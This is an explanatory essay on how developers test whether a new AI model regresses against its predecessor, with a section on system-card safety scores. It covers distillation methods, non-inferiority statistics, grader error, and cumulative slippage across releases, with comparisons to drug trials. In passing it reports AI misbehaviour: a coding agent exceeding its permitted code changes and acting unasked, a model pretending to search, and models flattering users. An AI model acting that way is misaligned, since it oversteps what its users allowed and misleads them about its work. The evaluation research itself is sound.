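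| Average change compared with simply installing the new model (points) | Ordinary error rate | Negative flips | Error rate under attack | Robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal distillation | −4.62 | −1.58 | +15.14 | +11.05 |
| Focal distillation on attacked images | −2.59 | −1.12 | +4.38 | +2.16 |
| Robustness-congruent training | −1.62 | −1.00 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

The new method mostly avoids the damage, but it does little to reduce robustness negative flips. The improvement of 0.18 points amounts to fewer than four of the 2,000 test images, and these flips became more common in three of the ten updates.

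Angioni and colleagues also prove that a model can still learn properly under a non-regression condition. As the number of training examples *n* grows, the trained model's error approaches that of the best model that meets the condition, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, the usual rate. The proof covers both ordinary flips and flips under attack. However, the best model that meets the condition may have a higher error than the best model overall.

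### Updating language models

Companies often build a product by taking a general language model and training a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for one task such as summarising conversations. When the general model changes, they have to train a new adapter. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, add a second round of training to this step. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and their loss decides token by token which model to copy:

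loss = average over tokens of [*m* · KL(old, trained) + (1 − *m*) · KL(new, trained)]

"Trained" is the model whose adapter is being adjusted, "new" is the updated model with its ordinary adapter, and KL is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The switch *m* is 1 when the model in training would choose the wrong next token and 0 when it would choose the right one. The model therefore learns to match the new model's probabilities where its own choice is right and the old model's where its choice is wrong. Training changes only the adapter, and the finished model doesn't need the old one to run.

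The best result was for the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, each with 7 billion parameters, on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how everyday descriptions continue. Negative flips fell from 10.3% to 6.1%, and accuracy rose from 72.9% to 79.5%. Yan and colleagues measure flips as a share of the number expected if the two models' errors were unrelated, and that share fell from 52% to 41%. By that measure, roughly 40% of the reduction in flips came from the new model's errors overlapping more with the old one's, and the rest came from its higher accuracy.

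It isn't clear why accuracy rose so much. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that the trained model combines the knowledge of both versions. The extra round of training may also have helped. The gains were much smaller when the new model was already far better than the old. Phi 1, a small Microsoft model, solved only 3.4% of a set of school mathematics problems, while its successor, Phi 1.5, solved 30.0%. The method lowered Phi 1.5's score to 27.0% and prevented almost no flips.

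MUSCLE doesn't check whether the old model was right before copying it. Echterhoff and colleagues tried adding that check on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and the results were worse.

| When the trained model copies the old one | Change in negative flips (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Only where the old model was right | −19.8 | +1.7 |
| Always | −25.8 | +2.2 |
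| Where the trained model is wrong (MUSCLE) | −34.3 | +4.5 |

This fits Yan and colleagues' finding that copying only correct answers works poorly. It also means that when both models would get a token wrong, MUSCLE trains the new one to make the old one's mistake. Echterhoff and colleagues consider this an advantage, because users may have learned to work around the familiar error. That is a reasonable argument for a summary that always leaves out the date, but a bad one for a model that gives dangerous medical advice, where a familiar error does as much harm as a new one. Echterhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the method could carry over biases from the old model, but they did not test for this.

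### When nobody has labelled the right answer

All these experiments had an answer key, which most of what people ask a chatbot lacks. If someone asks how to tell a friend that their business plan is bad, there are many good replies and many poor ones, and no answer key to separate them.

Focal distillation uses an answer key to set *c*(*x*), which marks whether the old model was right on a prompt. Without a key, the developer can only set *c*(*x*) to the same value for every prompt, so copying gets the same weight everywhere, as in plain distillation. If the old model explained things patiently and also flattered people, the new one learns to do both.

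A grader could supply the missing switch. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *FlipGuard*, use a reward model, which is a model trained on human choices between pairs of responses to predict which response people would prefer. In one version of their method, the old and new models both answer a prompt *x*, and the reward model gives the responses scores *R*(old) and *R*(new). A negative flip occurs when

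*R*(old) − *R*(new) > ε

where ε is a small allowance for noise. On those prompts only, an extra term in the loss raises the probability that the new model will give the old model's response. A second version is for training on ready-made pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. It counts a flip when the new model gives the preferred response a lower probability than the old model did, and then raises that probability.

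Zhu and colleagues tested both versions on four collections of human or AI preferences, covering general requests, helpfulness and harmlessness, summaries, and safety in Chinese. Up to three graders compared the old and new models' responses: a reward model and two language models, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo. FlipGuard reduced negative flips in all 22 of these comparisons. It also protected some skills that it wasn't specifically set up to protect. Ordinary training on pairs cut one model's score on school mathematics problems from 39.9% to 5.5%, while with FlipGuard the score was 24.7%. Plain distillation did almost as well, at 24.0%.

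So graders can replace labels to some extent, but they disagreed about what counts as a flip. The table shows their verdicts on one model after ordinary training on pairs of responses to general requests.

| Grader | Old response better (%) | New response better (%) | No clear winner (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 55.9 | 39.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 24.1 | 37.6 | 38.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 39.9 | 35.4 | 24.7 |

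The reward model and GPT-4 Turbo preferred the old model overall, while Llama 3 preferred the new one, so a developer's choice of grader would determine whether the update counted as a regression. These graders are now old. Current models would probably agree more often on questions of fact and quality, but questions of taste and values may have no right answer for them to agree on.

Even an unreliable grader is much better than none if its mistakes are random. Suppose 80% of the old model's responses are good, and the grader approves 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. If the new model copies only the approved responses, about 5% of what it copies is bad, compared with 20% if it copies everything. But graders' mistakes are often not random. People tend to like being agreed with, so a reward model trained on their choices may give flattering responses high scores. If the old model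 flattered users and the new one doesn't, the grader would mark the improvement as a negative flip, and training would make the new model flatter users again.

Written rules of behaviour are another possible substitute. A developer could write, for example, that the model should explain the side effects of common medicines and should not praise a plan without giving a reason. A grader would check the old model's responses against the rules, and the developer would train the new model to copy only the responses that comply. None of the experiments above used written rules in this way, so how well this would work is unknown.

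People can read rules more easily than they can inspect a reward model. If a rule protects a bad habit, someone can find and change the wording, whereas a reward model's preferences are spread over billions of numbers. Rules work best when compliance is fairly easy to check, such as whether a response refused a request, revealed a private address or recommended a dose above the legal limit. It is much harder to tell whether a response was tactful or condescending, so the grader has to rely on its own judgement. A response can also comply with every rule and still contain a habit that nobody thought to write about, which the new model will copy.

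The most sensible approach is probably to train the new model to copy the old one only on behaviours that people can check with some confidence, such as questions with known answers, clear rules, and the short list of repaired failures that a developer wants to protect. For everything else, the developer can leave the old model out of the loss and compare the two models after training, when people can still decide that a difference is an improvement.

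## How much evidence shows that a new model is no worse?

A test set is a sample of what people will ask a model, so a candidate can score above or below the anchor by chance. Developers often handle this with a significance test. They assume the two models are equally good and calculate how often chance alone would produce a drop at least as large as the one they measured. If the answer is less than 5%, they call the drop statistically significant.

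A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be a real regression, because a small test detects only the largest drops. A developer could pass every model it trains by testing each one on four questions, since even four new errors wouldn't be significant.

### A drop of one point

Suppose the old and new models answer the same 1,000 items, with 30 negative flips and 20 positive ones, so accuracy falls by one percentage point. Only these 50 items help show which model is better. If the models were equally good, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of 30 or more heads in 50 tosses is about 10%, so the drop isn't statistically significant. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends this calculation for detecting degraded language models. It is a one-sided form of McNemar's test, which dates from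 1947.

The calculation doesn't show how large the true drop might be. For that, the developer needs the standard error, which measures how much the result would vary from one test set to another. With negative flip rate *n*, positive flip rate *p* and *N* items,

standard error = √[(*n* + *p* − (*n* − *p*)²) / *N*]

The standard error here is 0.71 points. The 95% interval is the measured change plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or roughly −2.4 to +0.4 points. The new model may be slightly better than the old one, but it may also be more than two points worse.

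The interval would be much wider if each model had answered a different set of 1,000 items, because one model could get harder questions by chance. With scores of 80% and 79%, it would run from −4.5 to +2.5 percentage points, and the developer would need about 6,500 items per model to match the precision of the paired test.

A paired test needs fresh results from the old model too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because policies, graders and datasets change.

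### Reversing the burden of proof

A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that the candidate is worse than the anchor by at least the margin. The developer releases the candidate only if the results make that assumption implausible. With the usual 5% error rate, the condition is

measured change − 1.645 × standard error ≥ −margin

In the worked case the left-hand side is −2.2, so the candidate fails a floor with a two-point margin.

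A developer who releases a model unless it finds a significant breach of the margin is using the non-inferiority formula with a plus sign in place of the minus. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives an example in which the candidate is truly 20 points worse, the margin is 5 points and the standard error is 10. The rule with the plus sign releases this model 56% of the time, while the non-inferiority test releases it less than 0.1% of the time. Noisier results make the plus-sign rule easier to pass and the non-inferiority test harder, so a developer that has to pass a non-inferiority test has a reason to test thoroughly.

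A statistically significant drop can also be acceptable. Kübler and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.3 70B that stores some of its intermediate results less precisely to save memory. Its accuracy on 20,282 items fell by a statistically significant 0.29 points. But the 95% interval runs from about −0.56 to −0.02, so it would pass a non-inferiority test with a one-point margin.

The price of a non-inferiority test is that it blocks good models when there isn't enough evidence. An equally good candidate has an 80% chance of passing if the number of items is about

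6.2 × flip rate / margin²

where the flip rate counts flips in both directions.

| Margin (points) | Items needed if 5% flip | Items needed if 15% flip |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 770 | 2,300 |
| 1 | 3,100 | 9,300 |
| 0.5 | 12,400 | 37,100 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of items needed. At a 5% flip rate, a candidate that is truly one point worse also needs about 3,100 items to pass a two-point margin as often. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for planning the size of a test. Few developers appear to use them when they choose their safety tests.

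Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem. They trained small networks to read handwritten digits and required each candidate to be at most three points worse than the old network on every digit. In one set of runs, the candidates averaged 95.4% to 95.7% accuracy, compared with 94.8% for the old network, but the rule still blocked all of them. The test had only 35 to 37 images of each digit. A network that made no new errors on 36 images could still have a negative flip rate of up to 8%, so the test was too small to show that any candidate met the three-point margin. Zhang and colleagues say they haven't shown that developers can certify language-model upgrades on a realistic testing budget.

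Removing questions that are unlikely to flip can save money. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on 12,032 exam questions, with some randomness in its answers, and found 5,604 that it always got right or always got wrong. The remaining questions included 86% and 89% of the flips in two compressed versions of the model. Removal is reasonable for compressed copies, which tend to go wrong on questions the original answered inconsistently. It is riskier for a newly trained model, because the new model may fail on questions that the old one always got right, and those are the ones a floor is most meant to protect.

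### The GPT-5.5 system card

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it compared the model with GPT-5.4 Thinking on difficult prompts taken from real use. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives the share of replies that didn't break OpenAI's content policies.

| Category | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.971 | 0.979 | +0.8 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 1.000 | 0.993 | −0.7 |
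| Harassment | 0.790 | 0.822 | +3.2 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.925 | −7.5 |
| Hate | 0.943 | 0.868 | −7.5 |
| Self-harm | 0.987 | 0.959 | −2.8 |
| Violence | 0.831 | 0.846 | +1.5 |
| Sexual content | 0.933 | 0.925 | −0.8 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.966 | 0.941 | −2.5 |

OpenAI concludes that GPT-5.5 performs "on par" with its predecessor and that the regressions in most categories are not statistically significant. It doesn't say which regressions were significant or how many prompts each category contained. Without the prompt counts, outsiders can't tell how meaningful the regressions are.

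Suppose a test had 40 extremism prompts, and GPT-5.4 Thinking handled all of them properly while GPT-5.5 failed on three, for a score of 0.925. If the models were equally good, all three differences would go against GPT-5.5 one time in eight, so the drop isn't statistically significant. But GPT-5.5's true failure rate on such prompts could be as high as 20%. With 400 prompts, the same scores would mean 30 failures for GPT-5.5 and none for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the models were equally good, all 30 differences would go against GPT-5.5 only about once in a billion tests.

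The real number of prompts may be fairly small. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), for a faster model released 12 days later, gives extremism scores of 0.943 for GPT-5.5 Instant and 0.981 for GPT-5.2 Instant. If OpenAI used the same test for these models and GPT-5.5, the smallest number of prompts that fits all three scores is 53, with three failures for GPT-5.5 Instant, one for GPT-5.2 Instant and four for GPT-5.5. This is only an inference, and multiples of 53 also fit. Four negative flips and no positive ones wouldn't be significant either.

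In the card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI uses an exact paired McNemar test and calls scores "comparable" if they are not significantly different. By that definition, a 7.7-point fall on hate, from 0.904 to 0.827, counted as comparable, while a 5.1-point fall on sexual content did not. The hate test probably had fewer prompts, or more prompts whose results changed between models, some for the better and some for the worse. The term would mislead a reader who takes "comparable" in its ordinary sense.

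OpenAI investigated GPT-5.5's lower hate score and attributed it to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. That is plausible, but GPT-5.4 Thinking presumably faced the same requests and scored 0.943. The fair remedy is to correct the grading and rescore both models, but OpenAI published no corrected scores. Developers are more likely to look for grading mistakes behind a bad result than behind a good one, so one-sided corrections will tend to favour release.

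Several small drops together can be stronger evidence than any one alone. GPT-5.5 also scored lower on all four tests with images and on all three tests with simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, so 13 of these 16 scores fell. If each were a coin toss, 13 or more would fall about 1% of the time. That figure exaggerates the evidence, because the categories overlap and some of the old scores were too close to 1.000 to rise much. GPT-5.5 also did better on other safety tests, such as avoiding accidental deletion of users' data. Still, reporting "not significant" for one category after another summarises the pattern poorly. Kübler and colleagues suggest pooling the flips from every test into one comparison and separately checking for a large drop on any single test.

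OpenAI had firmer evidence about GPT-5.5 as a coding agent. It took records of coding sessions by its own staff, cut each one off at a fixed point and had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking continue from there. An automated monitor then rated the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. OpenAI estimates that GPT-5.5 is slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 Thinking in several categories. Some of the increases were significant, including in how often GPT-5.5 ignored limits on which changes it could make to the code and how often it took action when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of the misbehaviour was of low severity. The rate at severity 3 was 0.01% for both models, and nothing reached severity 4.

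The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *GPT 5.5*, calls this backsliding and also objects to how OpenAI treated a separate increase in fabricated facts. OpenAI suspected that the increase was partly an artefact of how it removes personal details from conversations. Mowshowitz argues that a developer without time to investigate a suspected flaw in its test has to treat the bad result as real until it does. A non-inferiority test also puts the burden of proof on the developer.

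Reporting has improved a little since then. The GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026 includes 95% intervals for a set of jailbreak tests, so readers can judge the results against their own margin. But OpenAI still dismisses a drop on hateful image prompts as not statistically significant.

### Rare harms

A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure, so 300 clean trials can't rule out a failure rate near 1%. In general, the highest failure rate that would still produce no failures 5% of the time is about 3 divided by the number of trials. A developer therefore needs about 30,000 clean trials to show that a failure happens less than once in 10,000.

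Comparing two rare rates takes even more trials. Suppose the anchor fails once in 10,000 trials and the margin lets the candidate fail twice as often. If the two models are equally good, each would need about 124,000 trials for the candidate to have an 80% chance of passing. The same problem applies to GPT-5.5 and its predecessor, whose true severity 3 rates could differ even though their measured rates match. If OpenAI had run 100,000 sessions with each model and found ten such cases for each, the new model's true rate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.7 times the old one's.

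Trials with real users have the same difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports early measurements from such trials, with "wide error bars" because the trials were small and bad replies in sensitive conversations were extremely rare. The measurements suggested, with low statistical confidence, that GPT-5.1 Instant was worse than its latest predecessor on emotional reliance.

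Developers can make failures more common in testing by choosing difficult prompts, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5. But a change in the failure rate on difficult prompts may not match the change in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an older model, removed its last reply and had the candidate write a new one. After release, they checked whether each kind of misbehaviour had become more or less common. Where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's difficult prompts cover only categories of disallowed content. For those categories, the difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, close to chance, and the simulation 92%.

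The simulation is less reliable for exact rates. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 cases, but the real figure was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product. Running the old model through the same simulation should cancel some of that error, but this comparison can't help with failures too rare to appear in the simulation. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has about a 10% chance of containing one. Developers still need difficult prompts to test for those rare failures and for attacks, because attackers don't behave like ordinary users.

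### Many floors at once

Suppose a developer sets 20 independent floors and blocks a candidate if it scores significantly worse than the last model on any of them. If each floor has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the developer would block an equally good candidate 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰).

The standard correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each floor has a 0.25% chance of a false alarm and the overall chance returns to about 5%. But the correction also makes real drops harder to detect. With 1,000 items and a 5% flip rate, the measured drop that triggers an alarm rises from 1.2 points to 2.0, and the chance of catching a true two-point drop on one floor falls from 88% to about 51%. A developer could therefore weaken every safety floor by adding more tests.

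Zhang and colleagues simulated this with a candidate that was 2.2 points worse in one category and 8 points better in every other. The margin was 2 points, and each category had 512 items. The table shows how often each of three rules led to the candidate's release.

| Release rule | 1 category (%) | 8 categories (%) | 32 categories (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No significant breach of the margin, with the correction | 92.7 | 98.9 | 99.7 |
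| Measured drop within the margin | 41.2 | 40.6 | 40.9 |
| Non-inferiority test in every category | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

This candidate's drop exceeded the margin by only 0.2 points, so releasing it would do little harm. All three rules would catch a larger drop more often. But in the simulation, the correction made the significance rule more likely to pass a model that should have been rejected.

Non-inferiority tests don't need the correction for multiple testing if the candidate has to pass all of them. A model that is worse than the last one by more than the margin in some category can be released only if it passes the test in that category, which happens at most 5% of the time however many other tests there are. But each added test lowers a good candidate's chance of passing them all. If it has an 80% chance on each of 20 independent floors, it passes all of them about 1% of the time.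 To restore the overall chance to 80%, the developer needs about 1,930 items per floor instead of 770, at a two-point margin and a 5% flip rate. This increase is a strong reason to keep the list of floors short.

Non-inferiority tests do need a correction when developers test many versions of a model, as they usually can, because one may pass by luck. In another of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, all 100 candidates were slightly worse than the margin allowed. Releasing any candidate that passed an ordinary 5% test led to a bad release 97.5% of the time, compared with 3% after dividing the 5% threshold by 100. A simpler solution is to choose one candidate on development data and test it once on items not used to choose it. If it fails, the repaired version needs to be tested on new items. The guarantee also covers only one release, so small accepted losses can add up over several.

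### Mistakes by the grader

All these calculations assume that the scores are right. For most safety tests, another model grades the replies, and its mistakes usually make the models being compared look more alike than they are.

Suppose a grader catches 70% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. The old model gives harmful replies to 5% of the prompts and the new one to 8%. The grader will flag about 13.0% of the old model's replies and 14.8% of the new one's, so a true rise of 3 points looks like 1.8. If the margin is two points, the new model would pass a large enough non-inferiority test. Adding prompts makes this mistake more likely, because it makes the developer more certain that the rise is 1.8 points.

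Some graders are much worse than this one. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) tested two models as judges of whether an answer stuck to the documents supplied with the question. Given one answer that did and one that didn't, the cheaper judge would rank them correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 78% for GPT-4o. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents did far better on clear cases. It flagged correctly 97.6% of the time on 21 real transcripts that people had rated at severity 3, but only 69% of the time on 63 borderline transcripts.

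People can grade a sample of both models' replies to estimate these error rates and correct for them. Each model needs its own estimate, because a new model may phrase harmful replies in ways that the grader misses more often. A developer can also check the whole procedure on a model that it knows to be worse. If the procedure doesn't detect the difference, its results can't justify replacing the old model with a new one. Kübler and colleagues ran this check with heavily compressed models, and their tests flagged all three versions that stored the models' weights in only four bits. They also reran the original Llama 3.1 8B with the same settings on different hardware and software. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the scores flipped, but the tests didn't flag a regression.

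## Does safety rise or slip when each release is compared only with the last?

A developer applies its release rule at every release, so small effects can accumulate. A floor that works well for a single release may still let models get much worse over ten releases.

Take the ideal case first. The developer measures the protected score exactly, sets the margin at zero and always uses the previous release as the anchor. If *s*₀ is the first model's score and *s*ₙ is the score after *n* more releases, then

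*s*ₙ ≥ *s*ₙ₋₁ ≥ … ≥ *s*₁ ≥ *s*₀

If each model must score at least as high as the last, the score never falls, however many models the developer releases. But the rule doesn't require the score to rise. If the first model refuses 90% of harmful requests, every later one could refuse exactly 90% without breaking the rule.

The guarantee covers only the measured score. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, so flattery could have increased with every release without breaching a floor. The guarantee also doesn't protect individual answers, because a new model can get some answers wrong that the last model got right and make up the difference by correcting others.

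### How a margin adds up

Measurement noise makes a zero margin impractical. With a margin of *d*, each release can score up to *d* below the one before it, and the guarantee weakens to

*s*ₙ ≥ *s*₀ − *n* × *d*

Suppose the first model refuses 95% of harmful requests and the margin lets each release score up to one percentage point below the last. After ten releases that all pass, the refusal rate could be 85%, and the share of harmful requests the model answers would have tripled from 5% to 15%. At the pace of Anthropic's Opus releases in mid-2026, about one every eight weeks, ten releases would take about a year and a half.

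A relative margin has the same problem, except that the losses compound. If each release may fail up to 10% more often than the last, ten releases can multiply the failure rate by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6.

The developer can prevent this cumulative slippage by requiring every new model to score within *d* of the highest score any release has reached. The total loss from that high can then never exceed *d*. Comparing every new model with the first release also limits the loss to *d*, but only relative to that first model. If scores had climbed from 90 to 98, a one-point margin would still allow a fall to 89.

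If measurement is exact, the best-so-far rule never requires a candidate to score higher than the current model. The current model was within *d* of the best score when the developer released it, and any new best score since then is its own.

### Noise and repeated attempts

Measurement error can let a worse model pass. Suppose a candidate is truly 0.5 points worse than the last release, the measured difference has a standard error of 1 point, and the developer blocks the candidate only if the measured drop is more than 1 point. The candidate would pass 69% of the time.

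A weaker model is more likely to pass if the developer can make small changes and try again. If three equally weak candidates each have a 31% chance of failing, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.31³, or 97%. Over ten such rounds, the score would fall by an average of 3.5 points with one attempt per round and 4.9 with three.

A non-inferiority test is much stricter because the developer must show that any loss is smaller than the margin. With the same margin and standard error, this candidate would pass only 13% of the time. But its half-point loss is within the margin, so it would pass more often if the test were more precise, reaching 80% with a standard error of 0.2 points. Precise testing prevents losses larger than the margin, but smaller losses can still add up over successive releases.

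A candidate's chance of passing can depend on which earlier release it is compared with. Suppose the last release is 2 points below the best one and the next candidate is another half a point worse. Under the original rule, with its standard error of 1 point, the candidate has a 69% chance of passing against the last release, but only a 7% chance against the best release, tested again alongside it.

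### Scores that look too good

Chance can also set a floor too high. Suppose a developer trains five candidates that each have a true score of 90, tests each on its own random sample of items and releases the one with the highest measured score. If each measured score has a standard error of 1 point, the winner's will average about 91.2.

If the developer stores that score as the anchor, with a one-point margin, the next equally good candidate will pass only about 45% of the time. The winner itself would do no better if retested. Best-so-far anchoring makes the problem worse when it relies on stored scores, because the highest score among twenty equally good models is about 1.9 standard errors too high.

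The remedy is to retest the old model alongside each candidate. In this example, that raises an equally good candidate's chance of passing to 76%. The test needs new items because the old model may have won partly through luck on the old ones, and reusing them would repeat that luck.

Picking the highest-scoring candidate can also hide a loss. If all five candidates were half a point worse than the model they would replace, the winner would still appear about 0.7 points better on average.

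### Biocreep in drug trials

Medical researchers have discussed the same problem since at least 2003. When an effective drug already exists, giving patients a placebo may be unethical, so a company may test its new drug against the existing one in a non-inferiority trial. Doctors may accept a slightly weaker drug if it has fewer side effects. But the weaker drug may then become the comparator for the next one. In *New Drug Approval* (2010), the US Government Accountability Office uses "biocreep" for the concern that successive drugs could get weaker until regulators approve one that is no better than a placebo.

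Requiring each new drug to keep half the effect of the drug it is compared with isn't enough, because only an eighth of the original effect might remain after three generations. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, raises this concern about stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open. Many trials of stents and artificial valves allowed a relative increase in bad outcomes of more than 50%. Three such increases in a row could more than triple the rate of bad outcomes.

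Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated chains of eleven trials to estimate how often biocreep would occur. The first trial compared an effective drug with a placebo, and the other ten compared new drugs with an approved one. Each new drug had to keep at least half of the approved drug's effect. In most of the simulations, new drugs were compared with the approved drug that had the highest estimated effect, which is a form of best-so-far anchoring.

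Biocreep was rare when each drug worked equally well from trial to trial, with at most 6% of trial chains leading to approval of a drug with little or no benefit. That share rose to 16.3% when the proportion of patients who could benefit from these drugs fell steadily from 95% to 45%. The comparator was then less effective than the old trials suggested, so matching it was weaker evidence that a new drug worked. Larger trials reduced the share of chains with such approvals only to 10.2%.

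Chains in which an ineffective drug was approved also tended to start with an unusually high estimate of the first drug's effect. The researchers estimated each new drug's benefit by adding its measured difference from the comparator to the comparator's estimated benefit, so the error carried over to later drugs. When they ignored the uncertainty in the comparator's effect, an ineffective drug was approved in as many as 48% of chains.

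AI developers have an advantage over drug companies because they can run the original model again on today's prompts. Drug companies often can't repeat the original placebo-controlled trials, so *A victim of its own progress* (2026), a paper on migraine prevention, recommends basing margins at least partly on those trials.

### Approval policies for medical software

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines whether biocreep could also affect software, and how a regulator could let manufacturers update diagnostic software without reviewing each update separately.

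The simulated software classified patients as having or not having a medical condition. It was scored on sensitivity, the share of people with the condition that it detected, and specificity, the share of people without the condition that it correctly cleared. An update was acceptable if it was better on at least one score and no more than five points worse on the other. This is stricter than an ordinary non-regression floor, which doesn't require any improvement.

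Feng and colleagues compared six policies. One approved every update and another approved none. Two used ordinary statistical tests with a 5% error rate to compare each update with either the last approved version or the first. The last two, which they designed themselves, tested each update against every version approved so far, starting with the oldest and stopping at the first failure. This works like a best-so-far anchor, because an update that is acceptable relative to every approved version must be within five points of the best one on each score.

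These two policies also limit how many mistakes build up. Feng and colleagues call an approval "bad" if the new version is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version.

- **Bad approval count.** This policy keeps the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window at or below a set limit. In the simulations, the window was 15 rounds and the limit was 0.2. Testing a candidate uses up part of an error budget, which becomes available again when the test drops out of the window.
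- **Bad approval and benchmark ratios.** This policy lets a manufacturer earn more budget by making real improvements. It limits the expected number of bad approvals divided by one plus the expected number of new "benchmarks", which are approved versions that have beaten the previous benchmark in a statistical test. It also limits the share of false benchmarks.

The second policy counts benchmarks because a manufacturer could easily inflate a count of approvals by switching back and forth between two versions that were each an acceptable replacement for the other.

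In the first simulation, the manufacturer proposed a long series of updates, each 2.5 points worse on either sensitivity or specificity and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating between the two. The policy that compared each update only with the last approved version approved about nine on average. Between the first and final versions, specificity fell from 78.7% to 71.9% and sensitivity from 78.8% to 71.5%, and both drops exceeded the five-point margin. The two new policies approved about one update each and lost about a point at most.

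The table gives specificity in four simulations, each repeated 50 times. The first two columns are for the final version, and the last two are averages over the whole run.

| Policy | Gradual decline: final (%) | Rises and falls: final (%) | Growing training data: average (%) | Large improvements: average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | not reported | 71.2 | 92.8 | 79.0 |
| Compare with last approved version | 71.9 | 80.1 | 87.9 | 77.0 |
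| Compare with first version | 77.8 | 74.9 | 88.4 | 77.8 |
| Limit bad approval count | 78.1 | 79.9 | 85.8 | 75.3 |
| Limit bad approval ratios | 78.2 | 79.9 | 85.8 | 75.7 |
| Keep first version | 78.7 | 69.7 | 68.8 | 68.2 |

In the second simulation, the proposed versions improved for fifteen rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of getting worse and ten of getting better. This time, comparing each version with the last approved one worked best, because each gain raised the floor. Comparing with the first version worked badly because the first version was poor, so later versions could lose much of their gains and still pass.

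In the third and fourth simulations, most updates were improvements, and all the policies that allowed updates ended with almost equally good software. The two new policies approved improvements more slowly, so average specificity was one to two points lower under them than under the last-version rule. That loss seems acceptable for software whose failures are serious, but it would be harder to justify for a product whose updates nearly always bring large gains.

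A final simulation varied the software's performance over time, so that a version could look better than its rival in one period and worse in the next. The policy that limited bad approvals ended with a specificity of 63.2%, compared with 77.2% for keeping the first version. Feng and colleagues prove their guarantees only for a population that doesn't change. They acknowledge that their two policies can't control errors indefinitely without greatly reducing the average performance of the approved software. They suggest that experts review the software thoroughly every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy.

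### Changing data and reused tests

In *Rejoinder to Discussions* (2021), Feng, Emerson and Simon agreed with two sets of critics that their policies needed substantial extensions before anyone could know whether they were safe in practice. Feng had already begun some of that work in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), which allows the patient population to change gradually. The method learns from recent results how readily to approve updates, and the software can decline to make a prediction, which incurs a fixed penalty. Feng proves that the average penalty from errors and abstentions stays below the penalty for always abstaining plus a small margin. This limit is fixed, so it doesn't depend on how good any earlier version was.

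Another extension deals with reusing test data, since the original policies used fresh data for every test, which can be expensive. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer who tried 50 modifications on the same 100 test cases. The initial model was already the best possible, so every modification made it worse. The developer learned only whether each modification passed, but kept making changes in whichever direction had passed before.

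With an ordinary 10% error rate for each test, the developer got at least one inferior modification approved in 75% of the simulations. According to the test results, the model's accuracy measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average. Procedures that corrected for the number of possible sequences of results kept the chance of approving any inferior modification to 10%.

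The simplest correction was very cautious. In a second simulation, where most updates were improvements, it approved an average of 2 updates of a possible 15. A more refined method approved an average of 5.5 by accounting for how similar the updates were to a plan the developer had written in advance. AI developers who reuse a safety test for many versions face the same risk, which is probably greater if they can see which items failed.

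### Do real updates usually bring gains?

The worst case requires a long series of releases, each slightly less safe than the one before. If most updates improve safety, slippage may be rare even when each release is compared only with the last.

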